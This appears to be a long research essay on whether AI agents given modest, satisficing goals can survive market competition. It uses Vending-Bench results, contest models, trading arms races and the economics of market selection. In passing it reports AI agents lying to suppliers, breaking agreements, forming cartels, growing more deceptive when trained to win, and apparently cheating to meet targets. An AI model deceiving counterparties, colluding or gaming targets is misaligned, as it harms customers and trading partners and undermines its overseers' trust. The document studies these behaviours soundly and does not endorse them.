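One Vending-Bench comparison bears directly on limited ambition, though it varies the agent's effort and not its goal. Andon Labs told Opus 4.8 to maximize profit at two reasoning settings. It earned much more at the lower setting, "High", than at the higher one, "Max", but still less than Opus 4.7.

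At the "Max" effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the lower setting. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses earlier text when the limit is reached. This happened more than twice as often at "Max", and Andon Labs suspects that the agent therefore forgot more of what it had learned about its business. A deployer who wanted only profit would have chosen the lower effort setting.

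That advantage may not last, because developers could remove it by giving the agent a better memory. It also doesn't hold for every model. Fable 5 earned about the same at every effort setting, so the lowest would still be the best choice because it costs less to run.

Running costs can also narrow a lead. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra earned $1,087 more but cost $706 more to run, so if the machine were real, the owner would be $381 better off with Astra. Sol would probably be the better choice for a machine with a tenth of the sales.

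### An experiment that would test the goal itself

A direct test would use one version of one model and change only its instructions. Some agents would be told to earn as much as possible by the end of the year. Others would be told to reach a set balance, say $5,000, and then keep the machine stocked and the customers served without trying to earn more. The second instruction must specify what to do after reaching that balance, because an agent that shut down would lose money for a reason unrelated to satisficing.

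The threshold can't be so high that the satisficer has to work like a maximizer, or so low that it has little to do. The experimenters could run the maximizer first and then test thresholds at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its average balance.

Half of the agents of each kind would also get rules of conduct, such as telling suppliers the truth, paying valid refunds and making no price agreements. This would give four groups:

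- maximizers without rules
- maximizers with rules
- satisficers without rules
- satisficers with rules

Comparing the groups would show how much each kind of limit reduces profit and whether an agent with a modest goal behaves better even without rules. Some evidence suggests the rules would have an effect. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which models explicitly told not to coerce others escalated less in the worst cases. El and Zou's models became more deceptive despite being told to be truthful, but this happened as they were being trained to win.

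A satisficer that reaches $5,000 in October has had no reason to hold back before then, and may have lied to suppliers all spring. The experimenters should therefore count lies and broken agreements separately before and after the agent reaches its threshold. Andon Labs has a usable definition of a lie that excludes honest mistakes. A false statement counts only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

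Each group should run alone and against rivals. Soltes and Jung of Harvard Business School ran 20 models both alone and in groups of four. To test whether competition works against satisficers, the groups of four need different mixtures, such as one maximizer with three satisficers and the reverse, because a satisficer might do well among others of its kind but badly once a single maximizer joins. Some games should also last several years, with suppliers who remember lies and a management that sometimes fines agents, since a one-year game without penalties favors agents willing to cheat.

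Five runs per group would be too few. If balances typically vary by about $2,000 between runs, the experimenters would need around 63 runs per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of $1,000. For two groups running alone, these runs would cost about $13,000 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $102,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

If the satisficers with a threshold at three-quarters of the maximizers' average earned almost as much as the maximizers, premise 1 would be weak even for a business whose goal is profit. If they earned much less and behaved no better, the limit would cost the deployer money without improving safety. If they earned less but caused far fewer complaints and broken agreements, their chances in a market would depend on whether the maximizers' owners had to pay for the damage their agents caused.

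## What happens when only beating rivals pays?

In positional competition, such as bidding for a contract, an agent that stops at a set threshold can lose to one that goes slightly further. This gives a deployer more reason to remove the threshold than in most paid work.

### Goals measured against a rival

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that economic growth can't satisfy the desire for things people value because they are scarce, such as social distinction and positions of leadership. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), The Harvard Crimson's review of his book, compared the problem to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view. Soon everyone is on tiptoe, and nobody sees better than before.

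Robert Frank, also an economist, applied the idea to spending. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) gives the example of some job candidates buying expensive tailored suits. The other candidates look worse by comparison and have to spend more too. Once they all have, each has the same chance of getting the job as before, so they might all welcome a limit on what anyone could spend.

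In many tasks that people could give to AI agents, success depends on beating rivals. A trading program has to reach the exchange before other programs do. An agent working on a lawsuit could always look for one more precedent, because the other side may have found one. An advertising agent competes for attention with every other advertiser. A cyber defender has to find and repair a software flaw before an attacker uses it.

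Most of these tasks end, for example with a verdict or a signed contract, but a designer can't know in advance how good the work will have to be. Nobody gains by spending more than the prize is worth, so costs still limit how far a contestant will go, but contestants can escalate a lot before they reach that limit.

### A contest for a prize of 100

Economists usually study such rivalry with a model that goes back to Gordon Tullock, as the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* explains. In its simplest form, two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each wins a share equal to its part of their total effort. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side nets

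100x/(x + y) − x.

The share can also stand for the chance of winning the whole prize. If the other side's effort is y, the first side's best effort is √(100y) − y. If neither side has a limit, they settle at 25 each, because 25 is the best reply to 25. Each then wins 50 and nets 25. The table compares this with the outcomes when one or both sides cap their effort at 10.

| | Effort | Share of prize | Net gain |
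|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |
| Both cap at 10 | 10 and 10 | 50% and 50% | 40 and 40 |
| Only one caps at 10 | 10 and 21.6 | 32% and 68% | 21.6 and 46.8 |

A firm that adopts the cap alone loses more than a third of its market share but less than a seventh of its profit, because it also saves 15 in effort. Its rival reduces its effort slightly, from 25 to 21.6. Judging the restrained firm by its market share would therefore greatly exaggerate how much income the cap costs its owners.

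The two sides have the highest combined gain if both keep to the cap, but each can do better by breaking it alone. Doing so raises that side's net gain from 40 to 46.8 and cuts the other's from 40 to 21.6. If both break it, they are back at 25 each, so a joint cap needs some kind of enforcement.

How much a side loses by restraint also depends on how strongly effort affects the result. Suppose that shares follow the squares of the efforts, so that a side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 80 percent of the prize instead of 67 percent. Two rivals without limits then spend 50 each and have no net gain. If one of them stops at 10, its share falls to about 14 percent, but it has a net gain of about 4. In the extreme case, where the greater effort takes the whole prize, a side that is known to stop at 10 wins nothing against a rival that spends 11.

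AI could make fixed limits outdated by making work cheaper. Suppose the cost of a unit of work falls from 1 to 0.1. Two rivals without limits would each do 250 units instead of 25, but they would spend the same amount as before and still split the prize. If one side kept a cap of 10 units, the other would do 90, and the capped side would get only 10 percent of the prize and net 9. A cap of 10 on *spending* would work as it did before, because it would now buy 100 units. A spending cap should therefore hold up better in positional competition than the step limits many businesses now put on their agents.

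These numbers assume that each side works out its best reply. In experiments, people routinely spend more than the model predicts, as Dickson notes. There seems to be no such evidence for AI agents. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found no published study comparing language models with people in contests of this type.

Agents might also be less aggressive than the model assumes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents in two competitive games tended to cooperate when they could, although the results depended on the prompt and the LLM. Agents like these might settle on a joint cap without being told to, but the vending-machine agents often broke their agreements. A joint cap also isn't always desirable, because rival bidders who agree not to undercut one another are colluding at the customer's expense.

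### Races won by millionths of a second

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, shows how long a positional race can last. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traced the race to the rules of the exchanges, which process orders continuously, one at a time. When a price changes in Chicago, offers to buy or sell related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. The first trader to reach one of these stale offers can profit at the expense of whoever posted it.

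Under these rules, no firm becomes fast enough to stop investing in speed. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, the exchange processes one order first, and the firm that sent it makes the money. Firms have therefore paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges' computers. In about a decade, the unit for measuring their speed went from thousandths of a second to millionths, and sometimes billionths.

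The size of the race was hard to measure because ordinary market data don't include the orders that arrive too late. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including failed ones, for 43 trading days in 2015. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

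The average race was worth about £2, but races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act as a tax of about half a basis point on trading, and that eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of liquidity (roughly, what they pay to trade immediately) by 17 percent. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The firms compete for this money and spend some of it on the race itself.

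Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and a firm whose programs stopped getting faster would soon win almost none. But slower traders stayed in the market. Firms outside the top six had posted about 58 percent of the offers that the winners took, so they often paid the tax. At half a basis point, the tax is too small to drive most of them out, and Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households needn't worry about it. Falling behind in a positional race can ruin a firm whose whole business is winning it, but it is only a nuisance for everyone else.

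Even this race put little pressure on the scope of the programs' goals, since picking off a stale offer is a bounded task.

### When fierce competition rewards a quick choice

If speed decides who wins, an agent may do better by searching less. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015) tested this in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition* by simulating populations of 1,024 agents that chose between urns with different average payoffs. Each agent knew what its own urn paid and could draw samples from another urn before choosing between them. The simulation copied higher-earning agents more often, with small random changes to their strategies.

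Each population faced one of three levels of competition. At the mildest level, each agent chose alone and competed only to be copied. At the middle level, two agents sampled the same urn, and the first to decide ended the search for both. At the strongest level, each agent sampled the other's urn and could take it, leaving the other agent with the urn the taker had given up.

Under the fiercest competition, choosing quickly beat searching thoroughly, and the agents evolved to decide after a single sample, however much the payoffs varied. They earned 2.49 on average, about what they would have earned by choosing at random (2.5). Under the mildest competition, agents took more samples when the payoffs varied more and earned 3.12, close to the maximum of 3.33.

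The drop in earnings is partly built into the game. At the most competitive level, two agents always divide the same two urns between them, so their average payoff is about 2.5 whatever they do. The loss of careful search is more informative. These agents still chose no better than their opponents when Hintze and colleagues matched them against random strategies.

So positional competition can favor agents that stop early, but not for the reasons safety researchers want them to stop. The agent takes one sample because a rival might take the better urn while it draws a second. A firm in the same position would have a reason to drop any check that takes time, including human approval. Whether competition increases or reduces an agent's effort therefore depends partly on when the agent makes that effort. Trading firms, for example, spend years and large sums preparing for decisions that their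 programs make in microseconds.

### How much of the economy is positional?

Economists disagree about how common these contests are. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that they waste a great deal, but his thought experiments show that position matters more for some things than others. Most people say they would accept a smaller house if it were larger than everyone else's. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation when others have six than two weeks when others have one.

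Kashdan and Klein criticize Frank for relying on several shaky assumptions, including that winner-take-all markets are widespread. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) makes a similar objection to Hirsch. There can only be 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but the total number of companies and the number of jobs in each aren't fixed, so a skilled worker who finds a good job has not necessarily taken it from someone else.

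We can judge how positional a task is by asking what would happen if all the rivals did a little less. Investors would lose nothing if every trading firm were 10 microseconds slower, but readers would lose something if every translator did worse work. Litigation is in between, since some extra research helps the court reach the right decision and some only cancels out the other side's. Advertising is mixed too, because it can tell people about a product they would want or just move them from one brand of soda to another.

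By this test, tax returns, insurance claims and software repairs are mostly not positional, and they look much more like ordinary paid work than a speed race does. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the economy is positional, and that share could grow. If AI makes ordinary goods and services much cheaper, people may spend more of their money competing for what remains scarce, as Hirsch expected would happen with economic growth.

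### Changing the rules of a contest

Even when rewards depend on beating rivals, whoever runs the contest may be able to restore a limit on how much improvement is worthwhile. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry them out together at a single price. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of a batch, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

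Firms would still compete on price and on how well they predicted the market, but they would have little reason to keep paying for more speed. A designer could then choose a response time in advance and leave it unchanged. The rule would make a fixed threshold commercially reasonable without requiring any firm to be more restrained than its rivals.

Getting such a rule adopted is difficult. Budish, Cramton and Shim put their proposal to the US regulator of futures markets, but Aquilina and colleagues point out that the few firms that profit from speed have a strong incentive to keep the current rules. Equally matched rivals in the contest model would both vote for a cap, but a firm that expected to keep winning might not.

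Another weakness of spending caps is that effort can move to wherever the cap doesn't apply. In American elections, outside groups can spend money as well as the campaigns, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* makes it very hard to limit what these groups spend. Sitaraman (2016), in *Contracting Around Citizens United*, suggests that rival campaigns could restrain this spending through a private contract designed to enforce itself. A court's limit on the length of a brief has the same weakness as a spending cap, because each side can still have its agents write a thousand drafts.

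A tax on something that all kinds of effort use, such as computing power, covers more of them than a cap does. Frank favors taxing positional spending the way governments charge for pollution. In the contest model, if a tax doubled the cost of effort, each rival would still spend 25, but 12.5 of that would be tax. Effort would halve, and neither rival would be worse off.

All these remedies depend on someone having authority over the contest. An exchange can change how it processes orders, a court can limit filings, and a government agency can decide how to score bids. But an attacker trying to break into a company's network doesn't have to follow anyone's rules, so the company can't safely fix in advance how hard its own agents will work to keep the attacker out.

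## Does a performance threshold rise when rivals improve?

A company that can't safely fix in advance how hard its agents will work could tie their threshold to what its rivals achieve. The agents would still be satisficers, but if rivals kept improving, the threshold would keep rising, and the agents could eventually do almost as much as maximizers.

### A threshold that follows rivals

Suppose a firm has an agent that looks for sales leads, and sets a threshold for how many good leads it should find each month. Every month the firm moves the threshold part of the way toward the number its rivals found the month before. If T is the threshold, R is the rivals' level and λ is the fraction of the gap that the firm closes each time, the rule is

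new T = T + λ(R − T).

If λ is 0, the threshold never moves. If λ is 1, it always equals the rivals' last result.

Now suppose the rivals improve by a rate g each round. The threshold falls behind at first, but a wider gap also means a bigger step. Eventually the threshold rises as fast as the rivals do. Its increase in each round, gT, then equals λ(R − T), so

T/R = λ/(λ + g).

With λ at 0.5 and g at 10 percent, the threshold eventually settles at about 83 percent of the rivals' level and grows 10 percent a round. If both start at 100 leads, the threshold is 105 when the rivals reach 121, and 123 when they reach 146.

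A firm can make its agent less ambitious than its rivals by raising the threshold more slowly, but the threshold still rises as the rivals improve. If the firm closes only a tenth of the gap each round, the threshold settles at half the rivals' level and continues to grow 10 percent a round.

The agent still differs from a maximizer, because it stops improving if its rivals do. It can also go further than a maximizer would, because its rule doesn't include cost. Suppose a lead is worth $50 to the firm, and each additional lead costs more to find. A maximizer stops when the next one would cost more than $50. If a rival has cheaper data and can profitably find many more leads, an agent that tries to match the rival may pay $70 for one. The same can happen if the rival's numbers are inflated, for example because its agent counts people who will never buy anything.

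### Satisficers can start the climb

Thresholds can keep rising even if no firm uses a maximizer. Suppose every firm in a market uses a satisficer that exactly meets its threshold, and every firm wants to be 5 percent better than average. If each firm moves its threshold halfway toward that level every round, the average rises 2.5 percent a round and doubles in about 28 rounds. If each firm only wants to match the average, the average stays the same.

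Many ordinary business targets are set a little above the average. If 20 firms each want to be among the top five, 15 of them are below their target at any time and have a reason to push their agents harder, even if none of them wants the best possible result.

This climb continues only while the agents meet their thresholds. If improvement becomes too difficult or expensive, they start to miss them, and the average levels off. The firms may then lower the thresholds, as Simon's account would suggest. But while a threshold stays out of reach, an agent may have a reason to cheat, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in July.

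### Firms that want average profits may stop competing

A threshold for profit can have the opposite effect from a threshold for performance, because two rivals can often both earn more by competing less. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) modeled an economy of many identical markets with two firms in each. Investors put pressure on firms that earn less than average, so in the long run each firm's threshold is at least the average profit across the economy. A firm keeps its strategy if it meets its threshold and tries another if it doesn't.

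In the simplest version, each of two firms can either compete or hold back, for example by keeping its price high. Suppose each firm earns 2 if both hold back and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

If both firms hold back in 10 of every 100 markets, both compete in 50, and only one competes in the other 40, the average profit is 1.3. Where both compete, each earns 1, which is below that average, so both experiment. Where only one competes, the firm that holds back earns nothing and experiments. Where both hold back, each earns 2 and has no reason to change.

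If the experimenting firms choose at random, a quarter of the pairs that were competing will both hold back in the next round and continue to do so. The share of markets where both firms hold back rises from 10 percent to 22.5 percent after one round and about 31 percent after two. This raises the average profit, so the firms that still compete remain dissatisfied. The process ends when both firms hold back in every market.

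The firms never have to agree on anything. If one starts competing again, it earns more for a while, but its rival then earns too little and begins to experiment, which soon erases the first firm's gain. As in the sales leads example, the threshold has risen, but here the firms meet it by competing less, at their customers' expense.

Dixon proved that collusion spreads to the whole economy under a few assumptions. Some pair of firms must collude at some point, and a firm that experiments must have at least a small chance of trying any strategy. If the experimenting firm always chose the best reply to its rival, it would always compete, and collusion couldn't spread. Collusion would still spread if the firm occasionally made random mistakes, even at a low rate.

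Two firms must also be able to maximize their joint profit while earning equal amounts. If a firm earned 6 instead of 3 when it alone competed, the pair would make more in total than by colluding. With random experiments, only one market in eight would then be colluding at any given time.

Finally, firms must not keep aiming for more than they can all earn at once, which is 2 in the example. Firms that want to beat the average by 5 percent break this rule, because their threshold passes 2 once the average profit passes about 1.9. Even the colluding firms then become dissatisfied and start to experiment. Aiming slightly above average therefore drives performance thresholds up, but it can break up collusion when the threshold is for profit.

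Dixon left for later work markets with more than two firms and markets that new firms can enter. Entry could matter a lot in practice, since a new firm could undercut both existing firms when their prices are high.

### How well the result holds up

Other models reach similar conclusions with different thresholds. In *Cooperation as a Result of Learning with Aspiration Levels* (Oechssler, 2001), the threshold always equals the population's current average. The players again learn to cooperate in a class of games that includes competition between a few producers.

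A rival can push a player below its threshold even if the player doesn't know how the rival is doing. In *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) studied two players in a repeated game, each with a threshold equal to its own long-run average payoff. If one player stops cooperating, it does well and continues, but the other falls below its threshold and tries not cooperating too. Both then do badly, which pushes them back toward cooperation. In some games, though, more than one outcome can last, and the players' starting thresholds can decide which one they reach.

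Cooperation is weaker when players keep changing partners. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999), a large population forms new pairs in every period, and all players share a threshold based on a measure such as the average payoff. Some cooperation can survive, but always among fewer than half of the players. As Bendor and colleagues explain, a player who takes advantage of a stranger doesn't have to face that stranger's response in the next round. Two supermarket pricing agents that watch each other every day are therefore more likely to drift into collusion than agents that deal only once with each of thousands of buyers.

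Random change also weakens the result. Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002), in *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, simulated 1,176 rules for choosing how much to produce in response to a rival's last output. The more profitable a rule was, the more common it became. Without random changes, the winning rule came close to copying the rival's last output, and two firms that used it earned almost the highest possible joint profit. When the simulation reassigned 1 percent of firms to random rules in every round, the most common rule earned 12 percent less than that. At 10 percent, it earned 40 percent less.

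These firms had no thresholds, so the simulation tests the drift toward collusion but not how thresholds contribute to it. Still, markets for AI agents may well be noisy, because deployers often replace their models and rewrite their instructions. In a separate round-robin tournament, the winning rule nearly maximized profit against its rival's last output.

An experiment with people gives the theory mixed support. Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006), in *Learning to collude*, ran ten sessions in which nine or ten participants chose among six trading rules and saw their own profit and the average. Profits moved toward the collusive level in eight sessions. Of 17 participants studied more closely in two of the sessions, 11 responded more to the average than to their own past profits, as people with relative thresholds would. But these participants weren't the ones who settled on collusion, so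 something else may have caused it.

Whom people compare themselves with also matters. In *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003), 162 participants in groups of three chose how much to produce. Each earned 1,200 points if all three produced the smallest amount, but nothing if all three produced the largest, because the price fell to zero. Participants who saw only their direct opponents' results competed hardest, and those who saw only the results of people in the same role in other groups competed least.

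Apesteguia and colleagues studied imitation rather than thresholds, but the reason for the difference applies to both. Within a group, whoever produces the most earns the most as long as the price is above zero, so producing more looks profitable even though it lowers everyone's profit. People who look at other groups can see that those who face less output earn more. A firm that ties its threshold to its direct competitors is therefore more likely to set off a rise in thresholds than one that compares itself with the whole economy.

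Collusion doesn't require satisficers either, since the agents in the vending-machine simulation formed cartels after being told to maximize profit.

### Relative thresholds for AI agents

An online shop that promises to match its rivals' prices could have an agent check their websites and match every cut immediately, which makes λ equal to 1. If all the shops do this, a shop that cuts its price has an advantage for only a few seconds, so it has little reason to cut. Prices could stay high without any agreement, much as they do when firms copy each other's output.

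If two shops pay $6 for a product and sell it for $10, and they instead tell their agents to *beat* the lowest price by a cent, the agents will reach $6 after 400 cuts. At one cut a minute, this takes less than seven hours. The shops would lose their whole margin, but their customers would benefit, so preventing a rise in the threshold is not always desirable.

Leaderboards can also create relative thresholds. If a firm always switches to the top-ranked model, its threshold rises whenever a better model comes out, even if its customers can't tell the difference. This policy also gives developers a reason to keep raising their scores. If the firm instead accepts any model above a fixed score, it can choose the cheapest one that qualifies.

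A service contract usually promises a fixed level, such as answering 95 percent of customers within two minutes. That level can rise at renewal if the customer asks for what other suppliers now offer. Suppose rivals improve by 10 percent a year, contracts last three years, and each renewal closes half of the gap between the promised level and the rivals' level. In the long run, the promised level is about 40 percent below the rivals' by the end of each contract, but it still rises by an average of 10 percent a year.

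Whether a threshold keeps rising depends heavily on how the target is worded. A satisficer can follow an instruction to match its rivals, to beat them, or to answer within two minutes. If every rival has the same instruction, only the instruction to beat the others is sure to keep raising the threshold.

### What it costs to fix the threshold

A deployer can stop the threshold from rising by setting λ to zero. If rivals then keep improving by 10 percent a round, they will be almost twice as good as the agent after seven rounds. The deployer loses nothing if customers don't value the improvement, but could lose the whole business if only the best supplier gets paid.

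The deployer can review the threshold once a year and base it on what its customers need, not on what its rivals offer. If customers don't notice whether an answer takes 20 seconds or 10, the deployer has no reason to go below 20. But customers' expectations can also depend on what rivals offer. Someone who was happy with next-day delivery may become dissatisfied once another shop delivers the same evening.

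A regulator or an industry body could set one threshold for all firms, so that none fell behind by keeping to it. But if the threshold is only a minimum, firms can still compete to exceed it. To keep it from rising, whoever sets it also has to remove the reward for exceeding it. A large buyer could, for example, give full marks to every bid that promises an answer within two minutes, and no extra marks for promising one within 30 seconds.

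The buyer then gives up any benefit from faster answers, and suppliers will probably compete harder on price. The buyer also has to set the standard, though suppliers usually know more about what is possible. If agents could answer in two seconds at the same cost, a two-minute standard could make customers wait needlessly.

A firm could also let the threshold rise as its rivals improve, up to a limit. The shop's agent might match any rival's price down to $7. The limit doesn't hurt the shop until a rival charges less than $7, which is also when the shop has the most reason to remove it.

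## Do markets eliminate those who do not maximize?

A shop that keeps such a limit while a rival charges less will earn less than it could, but may still earn enough to stay open. But premise 3 of the competitive argument requires firms with restrained agents to shrink or fail. Economists have argued since 1950 about whether markets have this effect on firms that don't maximize profit.

### Positive profit and maximum profit

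Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described the market as a filter that keeps firms with positive profits and removes those with losses. Like Simon, he thought that a firm can survive without the highest possible profit. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, however poorly they perform, and its motives don't affect whether it survives. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight.

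He also doubted that "maximize profit" is a usable guide for a firm when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of a large loss, it is unclear which plan maximizes profit. Much of the later disagreement comes from this ambiguity.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that a business prospers and expands when its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximizer, and otherwise loses resources, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximized. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) cites Enke's 1951 argument that if competition is intense enough, only firms that come close to maximizing will earn enough to survive. In that case, Alchian's weaker test has the same result as Friedman's.

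HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, a history of the dispute, objects that Friedman confused the profits a firm intends to make with the profits it makes. The same distinction applies to AI agents. Telling an agent to maximize profit does not in itself give it a market advantage, and a satisficer whose threshold happens to suit the market can outlast an agent told to maximize.

A firm's long life does not prove that its methods are good. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the two players are even again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A restrained firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence for restraint unless we know how many similar firms have failed.

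### How quickly an advantage adds up

Even if maximizers earn more, how quickly they outgrow other firms depends on the size of their advantage. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest their earnings. If one grows by 6 percent a period and the other by 5 percent, the faster firm has about 72 percent of their combined size after 100 periods. If the faster firm grows by 20 percent instead, it has about 94 percent after 20 periods.

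A firm that grows 5 percent per period is about 131 times its original size after 100 periods, even as it loses market share to a faster-growing rival. Losing share can put it out of business if survival depends on rank or if the market is too small for both firms to keep growing.

A new kind of agent will usually start with much less than half the market. If firms with maximizers start with 1 percent and grow 6 percent per period while their rivals grow 5 percent, they need about 485 periods to reach half. If they grow 20 percent per period instead, they need about 34. Luck can also hide a small advantage for a long time. If each firm's growth typically varies by 10 percentage points from period to period, a firm that averages 6 percent has about a 38 percent chance of growing less over 20 periods than one that averages 5 percent.

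An agent's advantage at its own task can also be much larger than the advantage it gives the firm. If an agent's advertisements are 15 percent better, the firm won't grow 15 percentage points faster unless it does little besides advertise.

### Surviving by hurting rivals

Friedman's claim can fail when firms are large enough to affect the price. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that such a firm can give up some of its own profit in a way that reduces its rivals' profits by more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

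In a simple example, three firms make the same product at no cost, and the price equals 120 minus their total output. If each makes 30 units, the price is 30 and each earns 900. None of them could earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm raises its output to 40 units, the price falls to 20. That firm earns 800, but the others earn only 600 each. If investors close whichever firm earns least, the firm that expanded has given up 100 in profit to make itself less likely to be closed.

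The other firms may copy it. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms that always imitate whichever firm earned the most in the previous period, apart from rare random experiments. In the long run, they produce so much that the price only covers the cost of making another unit. In the example, each firm makes 40 units and earns nothing. If one firm goes back to 30 on its own, the price rises to 10, but that firm earns 300 while the others earn 400, so it copies them and returns to 40.

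The theory depends on all firms having the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) proved in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that even a tiny fixed-cost advantage for one firm can undermine it, provided firms can adjust their output in small enough steps. If the favored firm changes its output slightly in the wrong direction, it still earns the most, so the others copy its mistake.

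When Apesteguia and colleagues tested this, people still competed fiercely. The researchers put 45 students in groups of three for 60 rounds and showed them one another's choices and earnings, but not how the game worked. In some groups, one member received a fixed bonus each round. With or without the bonus, the most common choice was 40, and average profits were about 40 percent lower than if every student had chosen 30.

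The same pressure can appear in contests. In *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Schipper (2004) extended the imitation result to several other games, including rent-seeking, where rivals spend resources to win a prize. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, two rivals without limits spend 25 each and net 25 each. If one raises its spending to 50, it nets about 17 and the other about 8. If the other copies it, both net nothing.

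These results favor more aggression than profit maximization would, and a firm that holds back earns less than its rivals. If one of the three producers makes only 20 units while the others make 30 each, it earns 800 and they earn 1,200 each. But the effect depends on the market having few firms, because one firm among hundreds can hardly move the price and so can't do its rivals much harm. It also depends on whose profits a firm is compared with. In Dixon's model, firms aimed for the average profit across many markets and drifted toward collusion.

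### Why a dividend maximizer goes broke

Another result favors a kind of restraint. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) studied a firm whose earnings depend partly on luck and which fails if its capital runs out. Its manager chooses how much risk to take and how much capital to pay out as dividends. They proved that a manager who maximizes the expected total of dividends, discounting later ones, is certain to bankrupt the firm eventually.

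Capital becomes less useful to a firm as it accumulates. Beyond some level, another dollar kept in the firm adds less than a dollar to the value of future dividends, so the manager pays it out. The firm's reserve therefore never exceeds that level, and a run of bad luck will eventually use it up. A firm that pays a steady dividend smaller than its average earnings can keep building its reserve, which gives it some chance of surviving forever.

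Suppose a firm starts with five units of capital. Each year it has a 60 percent chance of gaining one unit and otherwise loses one. If its owners take out everything above five units, the firm is sure to fail, after about 74 years on average. If they take out nothing, it has an 87 percent chance of never failing. A small enough steady dividend would lower that chance, but not to zero.

Even when failure is certain, it can take a very long time. If the firm started with 20 units and the owners took out only what exceeded 20, it would last about 50,000 years on average. The theorem matters most for firms with thin reserves and may have no practical importance for well-funded ones.

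Firms that don't maximize must also find investors. In the model, they can attract them only if the market rate of return is lower than the highest return any firm could offer. If the two rates are equal, investors fund only maximizers. But if non-maximizers can raise money, and new firms behave in diverse enough ways, practically all the surviving firms will eventually be non-maximizers, even if new maximizers keep entering. A firm with a large idle reserve would be a tempting takeover target, but Dutta and Radner left out takeovers and were unsure how much these would change the result.

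An owner could apply this by telling an agent to pay out $50,000 a year and keep the rest in the business. The payout would be capped, and the growing reserve would protect the firm. But because the owner's demands were modest, the firm would keep accumulating capital, which is not what safety researchers hope for from limited ambition.

### Maximizers do best when prices stay put

Friedman's argument works much better under other assumptions. Blume and Easley describe a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. Maximizers have the most earnings to reinvest, so they grow fastest and eventually dominate.

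When prices respond to what firms do, the most profitable way of doing business can depend on which other firms are in the market. For example, a cheap production method might use a scarce metal. As firms using that method grow, they bid up the metal's price, and a method that looked wasteful becomes profitable again. Blume and Easley found that if a market with changing prices settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But the market may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

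Investors can make selection immediate or prevent it. In a complete market, people can trade claims on every possible future event. If investors in such a market also have correct expectations, they never fund a non-maximizing firm, so it disappears before it produces anything. In an incomplete market, over-optimistic investors may push an asset's price so high that well-informed investors sensibly prefer to spend their money now rather than save it, and their share of wealth then shrinks.

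What an investor maximizes also matters. In a repeated bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it, someone who maximizes expected wealth bets everything each time and is broke after the first loss. The Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of wealth, is to bet 20 percent of one's money each time. Wealth then grows by about 2 percent per bet over the long run, while betting 40 percent makes it slowly shrink.

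Selection therefore favors a limit on the size of the bet. This does not mean that it favors satisficers, because an agent that follows the Kelly rule is maximizing growth. A deployer could get the same protection by telling the agent to maximize profit but not letting it stake more than a fifth of the account, which limits the agent's authority.

### Owners who ask for something other than profit

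An owner who cares only about profit may do better by giving a manager another goal, because of how rivals respond to the manager. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analyzed this practice, now called strategic delegation, in 1987.

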